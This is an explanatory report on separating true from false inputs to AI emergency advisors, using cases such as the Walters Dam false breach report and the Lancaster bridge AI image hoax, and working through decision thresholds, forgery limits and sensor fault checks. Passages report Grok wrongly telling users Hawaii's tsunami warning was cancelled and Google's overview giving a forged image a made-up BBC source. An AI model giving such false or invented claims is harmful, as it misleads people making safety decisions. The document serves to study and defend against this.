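# Telling valid information from disinformation in the inputs of AI decision systems during a crisis

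## What an AI advisor takes in during an emergency and how it can be false

An AI advisor takes in information about an emergency and gives assessments or recommendations to the people who decide, for instance, whether to evacuate a town or stop the trains. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), an evidence review by European science academies for the European Commission, lists uses ranging from flood forecasting to drafting situation reports. All of these uses depend on the information the system receives, and some of that information is false in an emergency.

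Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent. Disinformation is misinformation that someone makes or spreads to deceive. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) adds malinformation, which is true information that someone uses to do harm, so a check for truth alone will not stop it.

### From the event to the recommendation

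Suppose a town lies below a dam and, after two days of heavy rain, word comes that the dam may have breached. An AI advisor has to say whether to evacuate the town. One piece of information might travel as follows.

Information can become false on its way to an AI advisor even when nobody lies. For example, the origin might be a resident's post, a clip of brown water coming over the top of a dam with the words "is the dam going??". In the collection step, a program that watches social media copies the post but keeps only the text and the time of posting. In the retrieval step, the system searches for documents about the dam and gives them to a language model, an AI model trained on text that answers questions and summarises documents. The model writes "Residents report dam failure", and the advisor recommends evacuation. The summary has changed one resident into several, a question into a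 statement, and water going over a dam into a dam giving way. The system has lost the post's provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what happened to it on the way.

Something close to this happened in Tennessee on 27 September 2024, during the floods of Hurricane Helene, though the false report passed through people and agencies rather than an AI system. Officials in Cocke County received reports that Walters Dam, upstream in North Carolina, had failed. The county mayor, Rob Mathis, told everyone in downtown Newport to leave, and the Tennessee Emergency Management Agency (TEMA) issued his alert. Global News' *Hurricane Helene* (2024) quotes it: "The Waterville Dam has suffered a catastrophic failure" (another name for Walters Dam). The National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning over the reported failure, according to the broadcaster WCNC. About an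 hour after the alert, TEMA relayed word from the dam's operator, Duke Energy, that the dam had not failed.

It is unclear where the false report began. Duke Energy told WPLN that it had not reported any problem with the dam (*Tennessee's high hazard dams lack current emergency plans, flood mapping*, 2024), and the county was still gathering information on how the error arose when WBIR published *Cocke Co. leaders investigating false report that Walters Dam had failed*. An advisor searching the web that afternoon would have found a mayor, a state agency and the weather service apparently agreeing that the dam had failed. It might still find the claim today, because FOX Weather's *Tennessee dam suffers ‘catastrophic failure’ prompting emergency evacuations* presents the failure as fact in its headline and opening lines.

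### Three kinds of input

Sensor feeds are streams of readings from instruments such as river gauges, seismometers and satellites. ShakeAlert, the earthquake early warning system run by the US Geological Survey (USGS), uses such a feed. Seismometers send ground-motion readings to processing centres, software determines whether an earthquake is under way, and alerts go out to phones. Whether or not the software counts as AI, it does an advisor's job, and nobody has time to check the readings first.

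Reports from people include emergency calls, messages from field crews and statements by officials. SAPEA says that AI could already help staff handle medical emergency calls, for example. People can report things that no instrument measures. SAPEA points out that a satellite image may show how far a flood has spread, but not how many people it has trapped without safe drinking water.

The third kind of input is online text and images. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the AI overviews above Google's search results both answer questions about events in progress. They are tools for the general public, not for control rooms, but they condense online material into a short answer much as an advisor would, and their mistakes are public, so journalists can record them.

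### Five ways an input can be false

Instruments and people make errors. On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert sent out an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the alert to five seismometers. Three gave false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres had malfunctioned, one was faulty, and one, in an urban area, had picked up local noise. The first three are a small example of common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several apparently separate sources wrong together. *Artificial Intelligence Tools in Misinformation Management during Natural Disasters* (Komendantova and Erokhin, 2025) describes a case of human error during the Oroville Dam crisis in California. The National Weather Service posted a map of expected flooding. The map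 covered all of Sacramento County, and many people wrongly took it to mean that the whole county was under an evacuation order.

Information can also go out of date. At 10 p.m. on the night of the Walters Dam alarm, TEMA's *Flash Report #4 Hurricane Helene* relayed a warning from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, of "imminent failure" at a different dam, on the Nolichucky River. Twelve hours later, *Flash Report #5 Hurricane Helene* recorded that the water had crested overnight and that the dam was intact. The first report accurately described what the utility feared at the time, but a search for "Nolichucky Dam failure" could still rank it above the second because its wording is a closer match.

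Genuine material can also carry a false caption. After flash floods struck Nepal and Tibet on 26 August 2026, a video of water rushing past a giant golden Buddha drew more than 4.3 million views on Facebook. The Journal's *Debunked* established that the scene was in Nepal, but that the video had been on YouTube since at least 2024. Another clip, of a river undermining a house, came from Montana in 2022. In 2025, a video supposedly showing a Pacific tsunami passed 15 million views. AAP's *Tsunami images test truth after Russian earthquake* matched it to high waves at a beach in Durban, South Africa, in 2017. Nobody had tampered with the footage, so checking the picture for signs of forgery would not reveal the false captions.

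Some false inputs are deliberate forgeries. The Journal found two AI-generated clips of a dam collapsing in a compilation of footage from the Nepal floods, which also included real, verified scenes and had more than 8.2 million views. The floods had reportedly damaged dams, which made the clips easier to believe, but no collapse matched the clips. Attackers can also forge sensor inputs by spoofing, which means sending a fake signal that the receiver accepts as genuine.

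Input can also be false in a fifth, newer way, when an AI system earlier in the chain invents a statement. In July 2025 Hawaii was under a tsunami warning from 2.43 p.m. until after 10.30 p.m. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports that during those hours Grok wrote in one answer that the warning had been cancelled and Hawaii was safe. Four minutes later, it gave another user the correct information that evacuations were under way. Researchers call such plausible but wrong output a hallucination, and SAPEA notes that some of them expect hallucinations to remain a lasting feature of language models.

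AI systems can also add false details to someone else's forgery. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025) describes an AI-generated picture of an injured man that circulated after a real attack on a British train. Grok labeled it genuine. Google's overview described it, without evidence, as a still from a BBC news report, which gave the forgery a credible source. If a user reposts an answer like that and an AI advisor collects the post, the text may not show that an AI made up the claim.

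These five overlap. For example, The Journal found a clip of a jet flying over an exploding dam posted as the real cause of the Nepal flood. The clip was computer-generated and had been on Facebook since May.

### Why intent matters

A deceiver chooses the time, channel and content of a false input. A seismometer, by contrast, fails when its power supply or data link fails. Its errors are only roughly random, since storms and earthquakes damage equipment when people most need it, but they are not timed to do the most harm.

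Early on 4 December 2025, Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, received an image that seemed to show major damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. A magnitude 3.3 earthquake had shaken the area earlier that night. Misbar's *Trains Halted After AI-Generated Image Falsely Shows U.K. Bridge Collapse* (2025) puts the image's arrival at 00:30, when it was too dark to check the bridge by eye. A random fault would be very unlikely to produce an image of damage that a railway cannot ignore, shortly after an earthquake that made the damage believable.

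Some forgers plan less carefully and have aims other than stopping trains. Outlook India's *How AI Deepfakes Are Complicating Disaster Response In China* reports a law professor's account of why people make fake flood videos: some want to amuse, some want traffic for personal gain and some want to cause panic. The result for the advisor is much the same. People who want an audience forge what that audience is looking for, so forgeries collect around the emergency in progress. Most people who pass a forgery on may believe it. In The Journal's view, many of the Nepal videos spread without malice. The advisor can therefore infer little about the honesty of a video's original source from the sincerity of the last person who shared it.

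Easy forgery lowers the likelihood ratio of evidence, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the event happened than if it did not. A clear video of a collapsing dam used to have a high ratio because such videos hardly existed for dams that were still standing, but now they are easy to fake. Unlike a broken instrument, a deceiver can also find out what a filter looks for and work around it.

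### What a crisis changes

Time is short in an emergency. Mathis estimated that if Walters Dam had failed, the water would have wiped out the community of Hartford in thirty minutes and Newport about two hours later. Moody writes in *When the Waters Rose* that he and his emergency director had little time to verify the reports and acted on the information they had.

Reliable sources are also scarce in the first hours. The debris flow in Nepal reached the valley floor at about 8:30 in the morning, and the first misattributed video of it was online by lunchtime, according to *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* (Borkotoky, 2026). Komendantova and Erokhin observe that when official sources are slow, rumours and false claims often take their place. A system that relies on retrieval then faces a data void, a subject on which a search finds few reliable pages and unreliable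 ones fill the results. The void can close quickly once someone checks the claims and publishes the results. In a separate analysis, Full Fact found that Grok and one of Google's Gemini models correctly debunked two false claims about images by citing Full Fact's own checks, which were already online.

Disasters also damage communications. On the night of 27 September 2024, TEMA counted 74,700 power outages across Tennessee. A river gauge that stopped reporting then may have lost power, or the flood may have carried it away. The danger to people downstream is very different in the two cases.

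True reports can also look like errors. WPLN reported that during Helene the Pigeon River at Newport rose to 30.5 feet, at least 5 feet above its previous record. An official told Moody that the water around the hospital in Unicoi County, elsewhere in east Tennessee, rose 20 to 25 feet in 30 to 40 minutes. An engineer who saw such a reading on an ordinary day would suspect the gauge. During a record flood, extreme events have a higher prior probability, meaning that one should judge them more likely even before considering a new piece of evidence. A dam failure, for example, is much more likely than usual, but there are few past cases from which to estimate how much more. AI models have the same difficulty. SAPEA warns that crises are rare by definition and can fall outside a model's training data, and that current models may be overconfident precisely when they are wrong.

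The people who receive the advice are also under strain. Allred and colleagues review experiments in which people tend to believe incoming information, whether or not they are busy, and in which strong emotion makes them worse at telling true from false. *AI-Accelerated Disinformation in Crisis Scenarios*, a July 2026 policy memo by Oh, Kolla and colleagues, adds that journalists and officials who would normally check claims are overwhelmed during crises. It lists false dam-failure warnings during floods among the threats the United States should plan for.

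### Accepting the false and rejecting the true

Any step that filters inputs can fail in two ways. It can accept false information, as ShakeAlert did in Nevada, or reject true information. Oh and colleagues describe one cause of the second failure, the "liar's dividend", in which people who know that realistic fakes exist become more likely to dismiss real evidence as fabricated. An advisor tuned to reject fakes aggressively could do the same to a genuine video of a breach.

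For a given body of evidence, stricter screening lets in less false data but also rejects more valid data. After ShakeAlert issued the false alert, a scientist who works with the system said it should have discarded the bad data, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin. Operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations to prevent a repeat while they investigated, which also left ShakeAlert with fewer instruments to detect a real earthquake.

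Acting on a false report and ignoring a true one can both do harm. Network Rail closed Carlisle Bridge for about an hour and a half while engineers inspected it, which affected thirty-two services (1News, *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge*, 2025). Lord Hendy, the transport minister, defended the closure in a written answer, saying that Network Rail had treated the image like any other unsolicited and unconfirmed report (Parallel Parliament, *Railways*, 2025). Had the damage been real, running trains while waiting for certainty could have killed people. The decision threshold is the probability that a report is true above which acting does less harm, on average, than not acting. It can be well below one half when wrongly dismissing a report may kill people.

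The Tennessee case complicates judging a filter only by whether it catches falsehoods. By early evening, TEMA's *Flash Report #3 Hurricane Helene* (2024) included Duke Energy's confirmation that Walters Dam was standing, but Cocke County kept telling people along the river to leave because the river was flooding. Mathis later credited the false report that the dam had failed, and the action that followed it, with saving lives. If a filter had correctly blocked that report, some people might have stayed longer beside a river in record flood.

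## Deciding how much checking a decision needs

Checking inputs takes staff and time, and both are scarce in an emergency. Whoever runs an AI advisor has to decide, preferably before the emergency begins, which inputs to check most carefully and how strong the evidence must be before the system recommends a drastic step such as evacuating a town.

### Listing the inputs

It helps to begin with an inventory. For each input, staff write down who could alter it, how soon anyone would notice, and which decisions rest on it. For the town below the dam, part of the inventory might look like this:

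| Input | Who could alter it | How soon someone would notice | Decisions that rest on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| River gauge below the dam | Maintenance staff, or an intruder on the data link | Minutes if another gauge stands nearby, otherwise days | Evacuation, road closures |
| Phone call reporting a breach | Anyone with a phone | When someone reaches the dam | Evacuation |
| Message from the dam's operator | The operator's staff, or someone using a stolen account | Minutes, if staff ring back on a known number | Evacuation, calling off an evacuation |
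| Posts and videos online | Anyone | Hours, or never | Where to send crews |

The phone call needs the most attention because anyone can make one, nobody can refute it until someone reaches the dam, and it may lead the town to evacuate. Online posts are just as easy to forge. They are meant to decide only where crews go, but if a language model summarises posts and calls together, a post can also influence the evacuation without anyone having planned it. Staff should therefore trace each input all the way to the recommendation.

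Some people who could alter an input mean no harm. FOX 17's *Fake AI image of Wyoming bridge collapsing sparks real concerns* describes an AI-generated picture of a bridge in Wyoming, Michigan, that users shared more than a thousand times. The picture was easy to debunk and did not set off a flood of emergency calls. But Andrew Koeller of the local police pointed out that someone can screenshot a post marked as a joke, crop out the label and share it.

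### The decision threshold

Evacuating the town is a mistake if the dam is sound, and staying is a mistake if it has broken. Call the cost of a false alarm F and the cost of a miss M. Each is the extra cost of the wrong decision over the right one, so M leaves out what the evacuation would have cost anyway. If the probability of a breach is p, evacuating has an expected extra cost of (1 − p) × F and staying has one of p × M. The two are equal when

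p = F / (F + M)

and this is the decision threshold. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, credit the rule to Pauker and Kassirer, who proposed it almost fifty years ago for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient. In the dam example a needless evacuation costs 1 and a missed breach costs 9, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

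The threshold depends only on how bad a missed breach is relative to a needless evacuation, so a town council can set it by deciding how many needless evacuations it would accept to avoid one missed breach. In this example, the number is nine. The rule also needs well-calibrated probabilities. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves*, which derives the same threshold for medical predictions, assumes that when a model gives 100 people a risk of x%, close to x of them turn out to have the disease. An overconfident AI advisor violates that assumption, and choosing the threshold carefully does not correct for it.

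The choice of whose losses to count also matters. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, observe that the stakes differ between the agency that issues a warning, which may worry about false alarms, and the people who receive it, who worry about the hazard itself. They wrote down losses for a typical member of the public, built a warning rule from them and tested it on winter rainfall in Devon, England. Their rule issued more high-level warnings than a tool that the Met Office, Britain's weather service, used to draft warnings. They suggest that the tool may not suit people who are averse to risk. In their view, the losses are both the hardest part of a warning system to work out and the most important.

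### Updating on a report

Bayes' rule tells us how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. It is simplest in odds, where the odds of an event are p / (1 − p):

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it

Suppose that after two days of heavy rain the prior probability of a breach is 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. The 10% threshold is odds of 1 to 9. Getting from one to the other takes a combined likelihood ratio of 99 / 9 = 11. (The 1% already allows for the rain, so nobody should count the rain again as evidence.)

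A resident phones to say that the dam has failed. Suppose the town gets such a call in 80% of breaches and on 4% of similar nights without one, because people mistake water going over a dam for a dam giving way. The likelihood ratio is 80 / 4 = 20. The odds become 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. The town should therefore evacuate, even though the dam is still standing in roughly five out of six such cases.

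Few people would guess a figure close to 17%. Nixon and colleagues cite a study in which 553 medical practitioners worked through four clinical scenarios and widely overestimated the chance of disease, both before and after seeing a test result. This is a good reason for an advisor to show how it calculated the figure.

The answer also depends on how much worse a missed breach is than a needless evacuation, and nine times as bad is a modest estimate when lives are at stake. If a missed breach were 99 times as bad, the threshold for evacuating would be 1%, and the rain alone would raise the risk to that level before anyone phoned.

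### When someone may have forged the report

The 4% covers only honest mistakes. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that someone would forge the call on a night with no breach. The call then arrives on 23.2% of those nights, 20% through forgery and 3.2% by mistake (4% of the remaining 80%). Its likelihood ratio drops from 20 to 80 / 23.2, or about 3.4, even though the caller's words may be the same. The probability of a breach is then about 3.4%, so the town should stay put.

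The same reasoning gives a limit that holds for every kind of report. Let *a* be the probability that someone forges the report when the event has not happened.

1. If there is no breach, the report arrives at least whenever someone forges it, so its probability is at least a.
2. If there is a breach, the probability of the report cannot be more than 1.
3. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report given a breach divided by its probability given no breach, so it cannot be more than 1/a.

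When a is 20%, the limit is 5. The dam example needs 11, so no report that people would forge that often can justify evacuation on its own, however vivid it is. Extra detail does not help if the forger can supply it too, but a check that a forger would probably fail does help. "Someone phoned, and answered when we rang back on the dam keeper's number" is a different report from "someone phoned", and far fewer people could forge it.

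*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) reports a closely related result about systemic failure, a kind of common-cause failure. Even a surprisingly low rate of such failures makes high confidence very difficult to achieve, and evidence that looks overwhelming can lower confidence. In one example, Gunn and colleagues found that some analyses of the tests for prime numbers used in cryptography underestimated the error rate by a factor of up to 2^80. A forger who can make one call can often make ten, and then the limit applies to all ten together. A later section covers how to treat reports that depend on one another.

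### Choosing a forgery probability

Nobody knows a for a call about a particular dam. One can still try a range of values and see where the recommendation changes.

| Forgery probability a | Likelihood ratio of the call | Probability of a breach after the call | Limit for any report (1/a) | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 17% | none | Evacuate |
| 1% | 16 | 14% | 100 | Evacuate |
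| 2% | 14 | 12% | 50 | Evacuate |
| 5% | 9.1 | 8.4% | 20 | Stay |
| 10% | 5.9 | 5.6% | 10 | Stay |
| 20% | 3.4 | 3.4% | 5 | Stay |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5% | 2 | Stay |

The change comes when a is about 3.4%, or roughly one night in thirty. This makes the problem easier, because staff only have to judge whether hoaxers would strike more or less often than that, instead of choosing a value for a.

Past records can help estimate a. The relevant figure is the share of comparable nights, with heavy rain and no breach, on which a hoax call came in, not the share of past calls that turned out to be hoaxes. There may be only a few dozen such nights on record, so even a record with no hoaxes proves little. If a were 5%, which is too high for the call to justify evacuation, there would still be about a one in five chance of seeing no hoaxes in thirty such nights.

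Old records may also understate the current risk of forgery. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) notes that anyone can now upload a photo of a bridge to an AI tool and, in seconds, get back a version in which the bridge appears to be falling down. Forgers also respond to the news. *AI से स्टेशन पर भर दिया पानी!*, in the Indian newspaper Jagran, reports that fake pictures of flooded stations on the Bhagalpur line spread soon after a real track subsidence near New Farakka. The value of a should therefore be the one for a night like this, which is probably higher than the yearly average. But a real trigger also raises the prior probability of damage, which moves the answer in the opposite direction.

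If opinions about a differ, staff should average the values of a, not the breach probabilities they lead to. If staff think a is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, the average is 10.5%, which gives a breach probability of 5.4%. Averaging the breach probabilities for the two values, 14% and 3.4%, would give 8.7%. This is too high because the call is more likely on a quiet night if hoaxers are active, so its arrival is a sign that they may be.

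The costs should be treated the same way when people can't agree on them. Nixon and colleagues suggest starting from the probability p and calculating the cost ratio that would justify acting, (1 − p) / p. At 3.4%, a missed breach would have to be about 29 times as bad as a needless evacuation. Many towns would say that it is, and they should then evacuate even when a = 20%. An advisor that reports only "probably a hoax" therefore leaves out the costs, which the decision also depends on.

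An event may be real even when a report of it is proven to be forged. In late October 2026, a rail crash at Urda, in Spain, killed at least 69 people, and an aerial picture of derailed trains spread on X. RTVE's *No es una imagen aérea del accidente ferroviario en Urda (Toledo)* (2026), a check by the Spanish public broadcaster, found that the picture was AI-generated. RTVE had aired genuine aerial footage of the crash. If people forge pictures about as often after real disasters as after imaginary ones, an exposed forgery has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the probability that the event happened should go back to what it was before the picture arrived.

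### When to wait for another check

So far the choice has been between evacuating and staying, but staff can also wait and find out more. Suppose an inspector can drive to the dam and see for certain whether it is standing. Sending her costs 0.12 on the same scale as before. If the dam has broken, the delay does harm of 3, compared with 9 for not evacuating at all. After the phone call, with no forger about and a breach probability of 17%, the expected costs are:

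- Evacuate now: 0.83
- Send the inspector and wait: 0.12 + (0.168 × 3) = 0.62
- Do nothing: 1.51

Waiting is the best choice, even though the probability is already above the threshold. If the delay did harm of 6, the expected harm from waiting would be 1.13, and the town should leave at once. Leaving at once becomes the better choice when the harm from delay rises above about 4.2.

That harm depends on how far away people live. By the mayor's estimate for Walters Dam, a twenty-minute check would have used up most of Hartford's half hour but little of Newport's time, so the same report could justify evacuating Hartford immediately and waiting in Newport.

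A check is also useless if no possible result would change the decision. If the town will evacuate whatever the inspector finds, she should help with the evacuation instead.

Waiting provides evidence even when no new reports arrive. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) shows that weak evidence for a claim can make a rational observer believe it less, if stronger evidence would have been easy to get. The paper models experiments and publication bias, but similar reasoning applies to a reported breach of a dam above a town where many people have phones. Suppose the chance that a second person calls within ten minutes is 90% if the breach is real and 5% if it isn't. If no one else calls in that time, the likelihood ratio is 10 / 95, and the probability of a breach falls from 17% to about 2%.

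However, the lack of a second call is reassuring only if the phones are working. If the flood has cut lines and the chance of a second call after a real breach is just 40%, silence lowers the probability of a breach only to about 11%, which is still above the threshold. An advisor therefore needs data on whether the network is up before it treats silence as evidence against a breach.

### Why cheap steps need less proof

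The earlier call, which someone might forge 20% of the time, left the probability of a breach at 3.4%. That is too low to evacuate, but sending the inspector has a separate threshold. If there is a breach, her visit reduces the harm by 6, from 9 to 3. The visit itself adds 0.12 whether or not there is a breach. Sending her is therefore worthwhile if 6 times the probability of a breach is more than 0.12, which means any probability above 2%. At 3.4%, the call is enough to justify an inspection though much too weak to justify an evacuation, and a filter that deleted it as a likely hoax would lose that use of it.

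Staff can call an inspector back and lose little more than the fuel, but they cannot undo an evacuation in the same way, because people may have been hurt on the road and those who left for nothing may hesitate next time. Staff also cannot use what they learn in the next ten minutes to reverse an irreversible step. Such a step therefore needs stronger evidence than its direct harms alone would require.

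This is a reason to give an advisor more than two actions to recommend, which might include opening a shelter, waking the bus drivers or telling people to pack a bag. Economou and colleagues argue more generally that a good decision rule brings more benefit when there are many possible actions. The Met Office's warnings have four levels, from green to red, and the advice for the middle two is to be aware and to be prepared.

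Even small steps take time and staff, and hoaxers can use up both. PetaPixel describes a prank in which people use AI to put a homeless man inside a picture of their home. Police in Yonkers, New York, called it dangerous for the officers who rush to the scene and for the families inside. If ten false reports come in and there is only one inspector, sending her to the wrong dam leaves the one that needs inspecting unwatched.

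### The Lancaster bridge hoax

The hoax image of Carlisle Bridge is a test case for all of this. The British Geological Survey timed the earthquake at 23:23 on 3 December 2025, with a magnitude of 3.2 (the press gave 3.3). People in Lancaster felt it, and typical reports from the region compared it to a lorry hitting the building. According to Abo Marq (2025), in *U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image of Bridge Collapse Circulates*, Network Rail said it learned of the image at 00:30, just over an hour after the earthquake, and fully reopened the line at around 02:00. The hoax affected 32 trains, including freight trains and some as far away as Scotland. Abo Marq says officials halted them, while 1News says only that they were delayed.

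Engineers inspected the bridge and found it intact, as the law firm CMS recounts in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025). A BBC reporter also visited the bridge and saw no damage, and the BBC ran the image through a chatbot, which identified signs of AI generation. Nobody has confirmed where the image came from. Deciding whether to run trains required the inspection, because the chatbot could only assess the picture, and the earthquake could have damaged the bridge even if the picture was fake.

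Network Rail did little harm by stopping the trains. Tony Miles, a railway expert, told the BBC that the line mostly carries freight and sleeper trains at that hour, and that sleepers run slowly enough to make up lost time. Suppose, as a guess, that a train running onto a broken bridge would have been 10,000 times as bad as the delay. Stopping the trains was then right if the chance that the bridge was broken was above about 1 in 10,000.

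Even so, the forgery limit weakens the case for stopping the trains. If someone would fake such an image after one harmless earthquake in ten, its likelihood ratio is at most 10, and stopping the trains makes sense only if the chance of severe damage was at least 1 in 100,000 before the image appeared. An earthquake this small may not have been that dangerous to a railway bridge. If someone would fake an image after only one harmless earthquake in a hundred, a chance of 1 in a million could be enough. Network Rail probably had little reason in 2025 to expect hoaxes more often than that, and it could not see the bridge in the dark. On balance, stopping the trains was reasonable, but the same decision will be harder to defend if such images become routine.

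Naomi Owusu, who runs the live publishing company Tickaroo, argued for a clear process for checking such images before anyone acts. She noted that a metal fence was missing from the picture and that the nearby house might be in the wrong place. Someone who knew the bridge might have spotted this in minutes. But Owusu said that none of these details proved the image fake, and under her approach trains would have kept crossing while staff studied it. Lord Hendy described a better order in his written answer, published by Parallel Parliament. Response teams caution trains, suspend movements and send staff to inspect while Network Rail checks the report against CCTV, structural monitoring and what drivers have seen. A report from any driver who had crossed the bridge after 23:23 could have shortened the stop considerably.

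The judgement might be different at another time of day. At eight in the morning, a 90-minute stop would have delayed far more passengers, but it would have been light, and someone nearby could have looked at the bridge within minutes.

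## Checking whether a sensor has failed

Suppose the river gauge below the dam has read about 4.2 metres for an hour, then reads 9.0. Either a wave of water is passing the gauge or the gauge has failed. Staff can run four checks, starting with the quickest: whether the reading is physically possible, whether the level could have changed that fast, whether nearby gauges agree, and whether an instrument that works on a different physical principle agrees. These checks are for accidental faults, since someone who forges a signal can choose values that pass most of them.

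### Possible values and possible rates of change

A range check compares a reading with fixed limits. A river gauge, for example, should never report a level below the river bed or above the highest level it can measure. The check catches crude faults, such as a broken wire that sends the reading to the end of the scale, but misses wrong readings that fall within the limits. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) recounts how, in June 1980, a computer at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, put the digit 2 in place of some zeros in its routine messages. The messages then reported 2 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and later 200. A range check would have passed both numbers, because a real attack could involve either.

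The limits for rejecting a sensor's readings should be based on what is physically possible, not on past records. During Hurricane Helene, a limit set at the Pigeon River's old record would have rejected true readings when they mattered most.

A rate check, which compares each reading with the one before, carries the same danger. By an official's estimate, the flood around the Unicoi County hospital rose roughly 15 to 25 centimetres a minute. A limit of 10 centimetres a minute, which might look generous on an ordinary river, would have rejected those readings. A wave from a broken dam can rise even faster, so below a dam you can't distinguish a breach from a sensor fault by the size of the jump. The next few readings are more useful, because many glitches last for one or two readings, while a flood wave stays high for longer. If the gauge reports once a minute, waiting for two more readings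 takes two minutes.

A reading that changes too little can also be a sign of failure. The level of a river in flood changes constantly, so a gauge that reports exactly 4.20 metres for an hour is probably stuck, even though 4.20 metres is a normal value.

The system should flag a reading that fails a check rather than delete it. Deletion can hide a breach, and one deletion can cause more. If the program compares each new reading with the last one it accepted, and it deletes the start of a real rise, every later reading will look like an impossible jump from the old level, and the program will delete it too.

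### Voting among nearby gauges

Suppose five gauges on the same stretch of river read 4.1, 4.2, 4.2, 4.3 and 9.0 metres. Their mean is 5.16, which is higher than four of the five readings. Their median, the middle value when the readings are in order, is 4.2. If the fifth gauge had read 90 metres, the mean would be 21.36 and the median would still be 4.2.

Taking the median of several gauges' readings works like a vote. If at most f of 2f + 1 gauges measuring the same quantity are wrong, the median is guaranteed to fall within the range of the correct readings.

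1. The median is reading number f + 1 in order. Counting the median itself, f + 1 readings are at or below it and f + 1 are at or above it.
2. Only f gauges are wrong, so at least one honest reading is at or below the median and at least one is at or above it.
3. The median therefore cannot lie outside the range of the honest readings.

With five gauges, f is 2. If the 4.3 gauge also fails and reads 9.0, the median stays at 4.2. If one of the 4.2 gauges then fails and reads 9.0 too, the median rises to 9.0, and a system that relies on the vote will reject the only two working gauges. Three faulty gauges do less harm if some read too high and others too low, but gauges with the same fault tend to err in the same direction.

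The guarantee also doesn't cover a real event that only one gauge has detected. The gauge reading 9.0 metres may be the one nearest the dam. If the gauges are 2 kilometres apart and the wave travels at 5 metres a second, the wave takes almost seven minutes to get from one gauge to the next. The median stays near 4.2 metres until the wave reaches the third gauge, more than thirteen minutes after the first. A community with half an hour to get out, like Hartford below Walters Dam, would lose nearly half of that time because the system relied on the median.

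Voting suits sensors that measure the same thing in the same place, such as three gauges on one bridge. For sensors that are spread out, staff should work out what the neighbouring sensors would show if the odd reading were true. For example, if a river gauge shows a surge of water from a reservoir, the next gauge downstream should start to rise within seven minutes and the reservoir level should fall. If neither happens, the odd gauge has probably failed. A gauge on a different river would read normally either way, so it can't help staff tell whether the odd gauge has failed.

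### When two gauges share a fault

Agreement between gauges is much weaker evidence of a breach if one fault can set them all off. Suppose two gauges below the dam each raise the alarm in 95% of breaches and on 5% of similar nights without one. The prior probability of a breach is 1%, as before. One alarm has a likelihood ratio of 95 / 5 = 19, so it raises the probability to about 16%.

If the gauges fail independently, both raise the alarm in 95% × 95% = 90.25% of breaches and on 5% × 5% = 0.25% of nights without one. The likelihood ratio is 361, and two alarms raise the probability of a breach to about 78%.

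Now suppose that 2 of those 5 percentage points come from a fault in the radio link that carries both gauges' readings, and that this fault sets off both alarms. On a night with no breach, both alarms sound if the link fails (2%) or if each gauge has a fault of its own (3% × 3% = 0.09%). The total is 2.09%, more than eight times the earlier figure. The likelihood ratio drops to about 43 and the probability of a breach to about 30%. Each gauge is as reliable as it was, so testing the gauges one at a time would not reveal the problem.

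The town should still evacuate at 30%, because its threshold is 10%. A step with a 50% threshold would be justified at 78% but not at 30%.

Adding more gauges on the same link hardly helps. However many there are, they all raise the alarm together on at least 2% of nights without a breach, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 / 0.02 = 50, and the probability of a breach cannot rise above about 34%. The same limit applies to a report someone might forge. But if a third gauge of the same quality has its own link and also raises the alarm, the probability rises from 30% to about 89%.

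Requiring more gauges to agree does not solve the problem either. The table compares results for three gauges of the same quality, with and without the shared fault.

| Alarms needed before the system warns of a breach | Breaches detected | False alarms, independent gauges | False alarms, shared link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.99% | 14% | 11% |
| Two of three | 99.3% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
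| All three | 86% | 0.01% | 2.0% |

A cautious operator might require all three alarms, which cuts false alarms to one night in 8,000 if the gauges are independent. With the shared link, requiring three alarms instead of two barely reduces false alarms, and the system misses 14% of breaches instead of under 1%.

Staff can look for shared faults by listing what each gauge depends on (its power supply, data link, software and maintenance crew). They can also search the records for nights when both gauges gave a false alarm. This would happen on about one night in 400 if gauges of this quality were independent, and on about one night in 48 if they had the shared fault. Two joint false alarms in a hundred nights would strongly suggest that the gauges have a dependency in common.

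### Instruments that work differently

Another way to avoid shared faults is to use an instrument that works on a different physical principle. If the river gauges measure water pressure, silt could block several of them in the same flood, but it would not affect a camera pointed at the dam. The camera also needs its own power and data link, or it may still fail at the same time as the gauges.

Suppose both gauges on the shared link have raised the alarm, so the probability of a breach is 30%. The camera would show a breach in 90% of cases where there was one, and would appear to show one in 1% of cases where there wasn't. If its picture shows an intact dam, the likelihood ratio is 10 / 99, and the probability falls to about 4%, which is below the threshold for evacuation. In the dark, the camera would show nothing whether or not the dam had broken, so the probability should stay at 30%.

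A gap in coverage had a similar effect in January 1995, when Russian radars detected a research rocket launched from Norway. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, show that its speed and altitude resembled those of a Trident, a US submarine-launched missile. Russian satellites, which detect the infrared glow of rocket exhaust, could show that nobody had launched from the missile fields in the United States. But they did not cover the oceans where the submarines were, so they could not rule out more Trident launches. The Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

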